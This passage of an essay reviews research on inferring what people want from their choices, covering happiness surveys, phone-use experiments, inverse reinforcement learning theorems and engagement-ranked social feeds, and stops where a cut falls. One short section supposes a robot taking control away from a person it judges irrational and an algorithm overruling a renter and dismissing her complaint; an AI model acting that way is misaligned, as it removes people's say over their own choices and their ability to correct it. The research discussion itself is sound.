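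Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Infante and colleagues ask what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly, knew everything relevant and had complete self-control. He might still feel more like cake when he sees cake first. That feeling involves no error of reasoning, so we could remove all his errors and still not know which dessert he "really" prefers.

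The objection is persuasive for desserts, where the preference may be nothing more than the feeling of the moment. It is weaker for factual mistakes. We can say that the tourist would have looked right if he had remembered which side the British drive on, without assuming that his preferences about everything else are consistent. Most of the flat-hunter's possible mistakes fall between these two cases. She can correct her belief about the commute and choose again if she timed it on a Sunday, but if she would pick one flat on a sunny day and the other on a wet one, there may be no fact about which she would choose without error.

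Bernheim and Rangel's criterion partly avoids the objection because it can leave the cake and fruit unranked. Analysts need to assume an inner chooser only if they insist on ranking every pair of options.

### Is it a mistake to choose against happiness?

Someone who rejects choice as the standard might use expected happiness instead. By that standard, anyone who chooses an option they expect to make them less happy is making a mistake. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, hypothetical choices matched expected happiness 83 percent of the time, but the mismatches followed a clear pattern. The table gives results for Cornell students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

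| First option or second option | Would choose the first, happier with the second | Would choose the second, happier with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Practical career or following a passion | 35% | 3% |
| Higher pay or more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| Highly selective college or more sociable one | 22% | 3% |
| More money or more time | 14% | 5% |
| Saving the airfare or going home for Thanksgiving | 12% | 5% |
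| Apple or orange | 2% | 3% |

The students chose options that favored career, money or prestige more often than they expected those options to make them happier. If these mismatches were careless mistakes, they should run about equally in both directions, as they do for fruit. Asking the same person both questions seems to exaggerate the gap. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

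Benjamin and colleagues also asked how each option would affect eleven other aspects of the students' lives, including health, family happiness and sense of purpose. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38 percent of the variation in choices, the eleven other aspects alone for 21 percent, and all twelve together for 41 percent. So expected happiness also accounts for most of the variation that the other aspects account for. But in the choice between career and passion, adding the other aspects to happiness raised the share of variation accounted for from 24 to 37 percent.

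When the researchers asked the students whether any such mismatches in their answers were mistakes, only 7 percent said yes, though 23 percent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived pleasure against long-term success. People tend to defend what they have just said, so 7 percent is probably too low. Still, an observer who thinks the other students made mistakes needs a reason besides the mismatches themselves.

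Weak self-control could be such a reason. The researchers asked some respondents both what they would choose and what they would want themselves to choose, and the two answers differed in 28 percent of cases. When the researchers left these cases out, the other aspects of life still helped to predict choices, which suggests that temptation does not explain the main result.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists who see these choices as mistakes are misinterpreting what people want. They likely are in the case of the student who gives up some happiness for her family. This is less clear for the student who takes the higher salary, because that choice may reflect lay rationalism.

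### What happiness data can and cannot replace

These results matter because economists increasingly use surveys of happiness or life satisfaction where they cannot trust choices or have none to study. Such surveys have the advantage of recording how people feel after an event, so they do not depend on people having predicted their feelings correctly.

Economists often use reported happiness to put a price on things nobody sells, such as quiet. Suppose aircraft noise lowers people's reported happiness by 0.2 points, and each extra $1,000 of income a year raises it by 0.1. Economists would calculate that the noise does $2,000 of harm a year. But if people give money twice as much weight in their choices as it has in their happiness, they would pay only $1,000 a year to escape the noise.

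In all seven survey scenarios that offered more money or income, respondents favoured the money more in their choices than in their forecasts of happiness. Benjamin and colleagues warn that valuations based on happiness data may therefore exceed what people would actually pay. Whether $2,000 or $1,000 is the better figure depends on whether people are right to care about money as much as they do.

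The wording of the question matters too. In the Denver sample, people's choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction in 11 percent of cases, and with either of two measures of happiness in 17 percent. When asked about satisfaction, people may consider their whole lives, so their answers probably reflect some of what they value besides feeling good. The satisfaction question is less informative in an ordinary survey, where people rate their lives on a scale instead of comparing two options, because equally satisfied people may choose different numbers.

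Benjamin and colleagues also asked students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990, and which would have made them happier. The question bears on social progress, because average happiness in the United States has stayed flat for decades, which could suggest that Americans are no better off than their grandparents. Most students chose 1990 for both. Among those whose two answers differed, most preferred 1990 but thought they would have been happier born in 1950. A government that looked only at average happiness would miss whatever these students valued about being born later.

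Happiness data are therefore most useful as evidence about one consequence of a choice. The flat-hunter can learn from them that long commutes make people less happy than they expect, but she still has to decide how much that matters compared with a room for her father.

### Wanting without liking

In the cases discussed so far, people chose against their happiness by mistake or for the sake of something else they value. Research on the brain suggests that people can also feel a strong pull towards something without expecting to enjoy it or thinking it worthwhile.

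The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from "liking". Liking is the pleasure of getting a reward. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull toward a reward, triggered by the reward itself or by a reminder of it, such as the smell of a bakery. It differs from a considered desire, such as the desire to pass an exam, and can conflict with one. People mostly feel drawn to things they enjoy, but experiments on rats have separated wanting from liking.

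In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of their brains. The rats no longer ate food placed in front of them. Yet when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, the rats made the same licking movements as healthy rats, which researchers take as a sign of pleasure. Two years later, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated part of rats' brains, which made the rats eat more, but they did not show more signs of enjoying the taste.

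In Kahneman and colleagues' terms, the stimulation raised the food's decision utility without raising its experienced utility. An observer who judged only by behaviour would have concluded that the food had become better for the rats.

Licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, and the researchers' interventions have no everyday equivalent. The human evidence is even less direct. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and many addicts say they crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. These cases fit Berridge's distinction, but doctors cannot easily measure whether these gamblers want to gamble more than they enjoy it. No one knows how much ordinary behaviour, such as taking a second biscuit, comes from wanting without liking.

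### Paying people to put down their phones

Phone use is a good test of whether everyday choices reflect what people want, because people choose to use their phones dozens of times a day and many say they would like to do so less. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports a randomised experiment on the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

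The researchers paid some participants to use these apps less for three weeks. They compared them with participants who received no such offer.

| Period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payments | 56 minutes |
| Next three weeks, no payments | 19 minutes |
| Three weeks after that, no payments | 12 minutes |

After the payments ended, about a third of the reduction in app use remained at first, and about a fifth remained in the last period. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, in that using them today increases the desire to use them tomorrow. The participants seemed to take little account of this. They knew about the payments in advance, so anyone who understood the habit had a reason to weaken it by cutting back early, but they cut back very little before the payments began.

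Other participants were not paid to cut back but could set daily time limits for each app. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. They used the apps 22 minutes less a day over twelve weeks, a reduction of about 16 percent. Someone content with her phone use has no need for such a limit, so the participants who set one were trying to stop themselves from making a choice they expected to make.

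Here, as with the student on Sunday and Monday, the same person makes two conflicting choices, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion can't rank them unless someone decides which one counts. Allcott and colleagues side with the choice made in advance. In their model, self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on these apps, but that figure depends on treating the plan as what the person wants.

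A limit may itself be a forecasting error, the reverse of the hungry shopper's. A woman who sets one at breakfast may not foresee how tired she will be that evening and how much she will need a distraction. But the participants had twelve weeks to discover that their limits were too strict, and they could loosen them for the following day at any time. The limits kept reducing their use, which suggests that many participants still endorsed them after living with them.

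The same estimate implies that more than two thirds of the time people spend on these apps is not due to self-control problems. Most of it may be time they would have planned to spend that way. But a record of how long someone spent on her phone doesn't show which minutes she would have preferred to spend on something else.

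## Can a learning algorithm tell a person's values from a person's mistakes?

An algorithm that picks videos or reserves flats for someone has to work out what she wants from records much like those of phone use. Computer scientists call one approach inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores how desirable each outcome is, and the algorithm learns by trial and error to earn a high total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

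Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function from behavior. One is to make a robot copy an expert, and any reward function that leads to good copying will do, whether or not it describes what the expert wants. The other is to learn what a person values, which requires the right reward function.

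A reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour because a machine can use it to outperform the person, or to act for her in situations she has never faced. But errors also do more harm, because a machine with the wrong reward function may pursue the wrong goal far more effectively than the flat-hunter would, whereas a machine that copies her will repeat her mistakes.

### Fitting a formula to the two flats

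To infer rewards from choices, an algorithm needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that people always take the best option, a single slip would contradict it. Researchers therefore usually use the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always. For two options A and B with rewards R_A and R_B, the probability that a person chooses A is

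P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The number β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the better one. If β is 1, they choose the better option 73 percent of the time when it is better by 1 point, and 88 percent of the time when it is better by 2 points.

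Suppose that 88 percent of people similar to the flat-hunter choose the large flat over the small one. An algorithm that assumes β is 1 will estimate that the large flat is better for them by 2 points. The flat-hunter forecast the same difference, but she would have been 1 point happier in the small flat. If these renters care only about their own happiness and make the same forecasting errors as she did, the true difference is −1, and the algorithm's estimate is 3 points too high because it is based on choices that reflect their mistaken forecasts.

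The 88 percent also fits a stranger explanation, in which the renters want the small flat but tend to choose whatever they want less. In the formula, β would then be negative.

| Explanation | True difference in reward (large minus small) | Forecasting error | β | Share choosing the large flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The renters forecast accurately | +2 | 0 | 1 | 88% |
| The renters overrate the large flat | −1 | +3 | 1 | 88% |
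| The renters tend to choose what they want less | −2 | 0 | −1 | 88% |

Observing a million renters instead of a hundred would give a more precise percentage but would not help to choose between these explanations. The percentage may not reflect noise at all. If 88 percent of renters firmly prefer the large flat and 12 percent firmly prefer the small one, an algorithm that applies the formula to the whole group will mistake a difference in taste for carelessness.

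Some ambiguities of this kind are harmless. For example, doubling all the rewards and halving β changes neither the predicted choices nor the ranking of the flats. Other ambiguities disappear when the algorithm sees people choose in more situations. Mistakes are harder to deal with. If renters overrate every extra square metre by the same amount, their choices among a thousand flats will look exactly like those of people who love space and forecast perfectly.

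### Any behaviour fits any set of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this result. They call a complete rule for what a person does in every situation a policy, written π. A planner, written p, is whatever turns her reward function R into her policy, including all her reasoning and all her biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if together they produce the behaviour the algorithm observed, that is, if

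p(R) = π.

The algorithm is given only π and has to recover both p and R. This is like trying to recover two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless. They assume that the algorithm is given the person's exact policy, so watching her longer would not help. Asking her questions would not help either, because without assumptions about people, her answers are just more behaviour to explain.

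An algorithm in this position has no safe way to act on her behalf. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 that whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Her behaviour rules out no reward function, so that one could be hers.

### Why simplicity does not help

Many explanations usually fit any set of data, and scientists deal with this partly by preferring simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. An explanation on which the flat-hunter secretly hates everything she pursues seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that, by a standard measure of simplicity, it isn't. They also describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be:

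- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless of the reward function.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to every other action, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to every other action, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

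They call these pairs degenerate. In one, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she can never make a mistake.

Their measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Suppose the shortest program for a sensible account of the flat-hunter's wants and biases is 100,000 characters long. An extra 100 characters of code could apply the planner to the reward function to work out her behaviour. Another 100 could convert that behaviour into a reward function on which she wants to do exactly what she does. The shortest program for this degenerate pair is therefore at most 100,200 characters long, and may be much shorter. The same reasoning works for the other two.

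The explanation that she hates everything she pursues comes from reversing two parts of a sensible account: what she wants and how she acts on it. In the sensible account, she wants space and quiet and pursues them somewhat clumsily. If she instead wanted to avoid them but reliably acted against that aim, she would make exactly the same choices. The reversed program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity barely favors the sensible account. A machine that acted on the reversed account would do the opposite of what she wants.

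The proof depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which conversions like those above are short. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, although nobody has precisely defined a reasonable language.

They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine by a different amount. It also has to settle which choices count as irrational, but people disagree about that between and within cultures, and even change their own minds about it. The claim is plausible, but even if the sensible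 account were exactly as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give the algorithm no reason to choose it.

Other definitions of simplicity do not make the principle work. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the explanation in which she wants nothing is still among the simplest. They also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow combinations in which she wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what she does in others.

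### How assumptions break the tie

The theorem does not rule out learning what a person wants. People do it all the time, and they often agree with each other. If a toddler reaches for a hot stove, nobody concludes that he wants to burn his hand. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. They compare their result with David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". Köszegi and Rabin made such an assumption when they inferred a gambler's false belief from his bet, because they assumed that he wanted the money.

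We need more than one assumption to infer what the renters value from their choice between the two flats. If we assume that people mostly choose what they expect to be better for them, β is positive, which excludes renters who want the small flat but choose the large one. That assumption doesn't tell us whether the remaining renters forecast accurately or overrate the large flat. Asking tenants in both buildings how happy they are could reveal the 3-point error, but only if we assume that their reports are roughly accurate and that happiness was their goal. The earlier sections describe evidence for and against several assumptions like these.

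Information about how a person decides could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player stays in with a very strong hand, which her opponent can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She may want to win money and have calculated that he probably doesn't hold them. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he does. Both explanations fit her action, but someone who could see her reasoning would know whether she was calculating the odds or judging his manner.

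Nobody can yet infer a person's reasoning from her brain activity in this way. Even a complete record of that activity would need interpretation, because nothing in it would be labeled "estimate of his hand". The poker player could explain her reasoning, but her explanation would be a self-report, so we would again have to decide whether to believe it.

### Building in temptation and false beliefs

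One way to supply the missing assumptions is to build a model of particular mistakes into the algorithm. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give the immediate future too much weight compared with the more distant future. Their algorithm calculates how probable many different combinations of wants, beliefs and biases are, given what a person did.

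In their model, a person values a reward that is d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how strongly she discounts. If k is 1, she values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers the $110, but 30 days later she will prefer the $100.

Evans and colleagues imagined Alice walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. She sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but comes to a doughnut shop just before it and goes in. A standard algorithm has trouble explaining this, because if she wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to another doughnut shop slightly closer to where she started. Their algorithm can infer that she preferred the café but did not foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be at close range. It can also infer that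 she only slightly prefers the café, because otherwise she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

Beth has similar preferences but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without information about her beliefs, the algorithm cannot rule out that she took this route to reach a noodle shop, not knowing it was closed.

The algorithm can infer that a person prefers the option she chose less often. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two occasions and goes to the café on one. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, but the new algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, which seems right for three meals, and it rises if the algorithm starts with a stronger assumption that people do not choose at random.

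Evans and colleagues tested whether people reason in the same way by showing the walks to 120 participants, who rated several explanations of each. The participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanation that Alice had given in to temptation and Beth had avoided it, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

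This is evidence that the algorithm uses assumptions people find natural. It can't show that the assumptions are true, because Alice and Beth are invented and have only the preferences the researchers gave them. The model also settles by definition a question that Bernheim and Rangel thought choices could not settle. It treats the café as Alice's real preference because the café is worth more to her before any discounting. By the same definition, the plan the student made on Sunday would show her real preference, rather than the choice she made on Monday.

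### Learning the bias from examples

An algorithm that models two biases will still misinterpret the choices of people who have a third. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and might then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

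Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes through small grids with rewards and obstacles. There were twelve kinds, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and half of the twelve also chose with random noise.

Because of the impossibility theorem, the researchers had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the algorithm was given the person's goals for some of the tasks and could learn the person's bias from those. In the other, it was given no goals but started from a planner trained to be nearly rational and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

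The table shows how much real reward a machine earned when it acted on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. All these methods used the same kind of neural network.

| Method | Average reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67% |
| Assume noisy-rational choice | 80% |
| Learn the bias, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learn the bias, starting from a nearly rational planner | 86% |
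| Learn the bias and the goals together, with no such start | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. When the simulated people chose perfectly, the algorithm without a rational starting point predicted 72 percent of their actions in new grids, while the algorithm with one predicted about 64 percent. Yet the better predictor earned almost no reward, because it had found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour but were each wrong. A company that checks its model of users only by how well it predicts their next choice would not detect this failure.

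Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains from learning the bias, because the neural network planned imprecisely. When the simulated people chose perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98 percent of the possible reward, about 10 percentage points more than the methods that learned the bias. But it earned as little as 9 percent when people chose with random noise, and it averaged 72 percent across all twelve kinds of simulated people, well below the learning methods. Learning the bias therefore seems worthwhile when the observer does not know how people choose, at least in small simulated grids.

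The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may be the weakest part of the approach outside a simulation, because both the size and the direction of people's forecasting errors vary with the situation.

### When a bias gives more away

Mistakes can also make it easier to infer what a person wants, if the observer knows which mistakes she makes. If a perfectly rational renter takes the large flat every time, we learn that she prefers it, but not whether it is better for her by 0.1 or by 10. A noisy-rational renter with a β of 1 would take it 52 percent of the time if the difference were 0.1 and nearly always if it were 10, so we can infer how strongly she prefers it from how often she takes it.

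Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that noisy choice can be more informative than perfect choice, then tested other biases in simulation. These included short-sightedness, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, and a version of duration neglect in which people care about the best moment instead of the total. Every bias except one, which changes how people weigh gains and losses, had some strength at which an observer who knew the bias learned more from a biased person than from a rational one.

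One of their simulations involved a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whether or not she cared about speed, but one who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The observer began with four possible descriptions of what the driver wanted. The observer typically gave the true description a probability of about 50 percent after watching the short-sighted driver, but only about 25 percent, which is no better than guessing, after watching the far-sighted one.

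This works only if the observer knows about the bias. When he wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisy-rational, his conclusions were often worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she has not noticed a larger one further away. An observer who thinks she weighed both will conclude that the larger one is not worth much to her.

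In many cases, however, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. If this holds for real people, research on forecasting errors could be useful to an algorithm even though psychologists disagree about the size of the errors. Knowing that people overrate the effects of a move would matter more than knowing whether they overrate them by one point or three.

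These results come only from simulations, and Chan and colleagues explain why it would be hard to run the test with real people. To check an algorithm's answers, researchers would have to know what the participants really wanted. They would have to infer that from what the participants did or said, using the same kind of assumptions they were trying to test.

### Small errors in the model of choice

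No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any set of observed actions in a task with a continuous range of actions, they could construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very different from the inferred one. This person deviates from the model only at the actions the algorithm happens to observe, which real people are unlikely to do.

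They also proved a more encouraging result. If choices respond to rewards in a sufficiently regular way, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of choice,

where c is larger when the probabilities of people's choices depend more sharply on the rewards. Halving the error in the model then halves the maximum expected error in the reward. The regularity condition roughly means that if a higher reward makes an action less likely, an even higher reward can't make it likely again. This holds for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, because making the chocolate better will never drive her back to vanilla.

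Hong and colleagues acknowledge that simple exceptions exist. People who plan around their own weaknesses may be among them. For example, if doughnuts tempt Beth only slightly, she can walk past the doughnut shop on her way to the café. If they tempt her more, she takes the detour to avoid the shop. If she likes doughnuts better than anything at the café, she takes the street with the shop and eats there.

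The researchers also tested the idea on real people with a video game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The game's goal is obvious, so the researchers already knew what the players wanted. Ten people played, and many crashed before they moved far enough sideways because they didn't allow properly for gravity. An observer who thought they were playing well might conclude that they were aiming somewhere else. The algorithm's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers changed its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how people really played.

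This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the players made only mistakes of skill. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model of choice were correct, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. In 2024 they measured how wrong it can become. They scored the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible ways of behaving identically. If an algorithm is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.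 At that distance, one reward function is almost useless as a guide to the other.

An invented example shows how such a small error can do so much damage. Suppose a woman values rewards a year away at 90 percent of present ones. We add to her reward function a bonus of 90 for moving into a certain flat and a penalty of 100 for moving out a year later. On the day she moves in, the penalty counts as 90 to her and cancels the bonus. She will behave the same with or without the two additions, so an algorithm cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward function includes them.

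Suppose an observer thinks she values next year's rewards at 91 percent. He would calculate that a bonus of 91 and a penalty of 100 cancel out, so he couldn't use her behaviour to rule out a reward function that contains them. But at her real discount rate, they give her a net gain of 1 for moving in. If both were 10,000 times larger, the net gain would be 10,000, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. A machine that used this reward function with her real discount rate would put her in that flat however much she disliked it.

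A researcher could exclude such odd reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still a candidate. That is easier if an algorithm only has to weigh rent, space and commuting time than if it can assign any value to any situation.

A wrong value of β does much less harm, because it changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their ranking, as long as β is positive.

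The two groups disagree partly about how to measure an error. Hong and colleagues measure it by the numerical distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be misleading. If the large flat is better by 0.01 and the algorithm estimates that it is worse by 0.01, the distance is tiny but the ranking is wrong. An algorithm that estimates the flat to be better by 100 when it is better by 1 is much further off numerically, yet it still ranks the flats correctly. Someone choosing a flat should care more about the ranking, although a wrong ranking does little harm when the flats are almost equally good.

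*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out both how many reward functions fit a given pattern of behaviour and how far that behaviour can depart from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions. The results are exact, but they cover what an algorithm can guarantee, not how often it would go badly wrong with ordinary people and a sensible list of things they might want.

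An algorithm can also be mistaken about which options a person had, and this kind of error may be more common in practice. In 2020 Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showed that it can make the algorithm go catastrophically wrong. For instance, if the small flat does not allow pets, a dog owner's choice of the large one is not evidence of how much she values space.

### Acting on a diagnosis

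An algorithm that had learned to recognise mistakes would have a reason to prevent them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her, because her own decisions would satisfy them less well. They add that their mathematics leaves out self-determination, so it cannot show what she would lose if the robot took over.

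The risk is greater if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose an algorithm learns from tenants' reports that renters overrate large flats by 3 points, and starts booking small ones for them. Renters who cared only about their own happiness would be better off, but the algorithm would also overrule the woman who wanted a room for her father. If she complained, it could count her complaint as part of the mistake.

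## What do recommender systems and AI models learn from clicks and ratings?

Companies already use algorithms to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Social media feeds rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply or keep watching, and AI companies train their models partly on which answers people prefer. Both methods treat a quick reaction as evidence of a preference. Companies can average out random differences between reactions and preferences by collecting more data, but if reactions mostly stray in one direction, more data will only make companies more confident in a wrong estimate.

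### A feed that people regret

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company could mistakenly build a feed that people can't put down, even without the obvious motive that selling advertising provides. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have hoped someone would take them away.

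In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user. If the item on the screen appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues count its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

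- v is the average value of an item to her reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that her reflective self is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to her impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

While her reflective self is interested, she gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she would like to leave, but she carries on until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. There are p/(1 − p) of these extra items on average, and each costs her W. So

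expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

She does not open the app if the expected benefit is below zero. In an invented example, v is 2 and W is 1, and the company tries several changes to the feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
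| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company can count the items but can't see how much the user benefits. Making the feed more interesting or more moreish raises the count from 10 to 19, so the company would call either change a success. If it keeps adding moreishness, her visits grow to 20 items, at which point she gains nothing from them, and then she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, when moreishness is the only thing the company can change, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. They think this may be why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts.

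Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content may also be more worthwhile. Suppose v rises steadily from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then rises from 10 at p = 0 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, and falls after that. A company would need to know which side of the peak it was on, and it can't tell that from the length of visits.

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p or q for any real platform. They also judge what is good for the user by her planning self's preferences, as did the researchers who paid people to use their phones less. Finally, they assume that she can judge accurately, before opening the app, how much a visit will be worth to her. If she overestimates this, she may keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off, and the company will not learn of the problem from her leaving.

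### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

Researchers have to ask users to find out whether a real feed departs from what they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for two minutes.

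Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's selection differed from the recent tweets.

| Outcome | Difference |
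|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are small, but the algorithm clearly favoured angry and divisive tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its ranking than with a feed of recent tweets. A company that looked only at behaviour would conclude that users liked the ranking better. Engagement was a tolerable guide to what users said they wanted, except on politics. When asked, they liked the ranking slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less.

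Milli and colleagues also tested a feed that followed users' answers instead. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and the new feed was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, which many users apparently minded more.

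The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had already picked about half of them for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from the other side that people would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study measured reactions to single tweets. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation within three months.

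Users' answers are not necessarily closer to the truth than their clicks. Someone who says she does not want angry political tweets may be describing the reader she would like to be. The study shows that answers and clicks conflict on politics, and a company still has to decide which to rely on.

### When a reply means disagreement

Some kinds of engagement may be much better evidence of what people want than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. They used a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. For each person, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of the values are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

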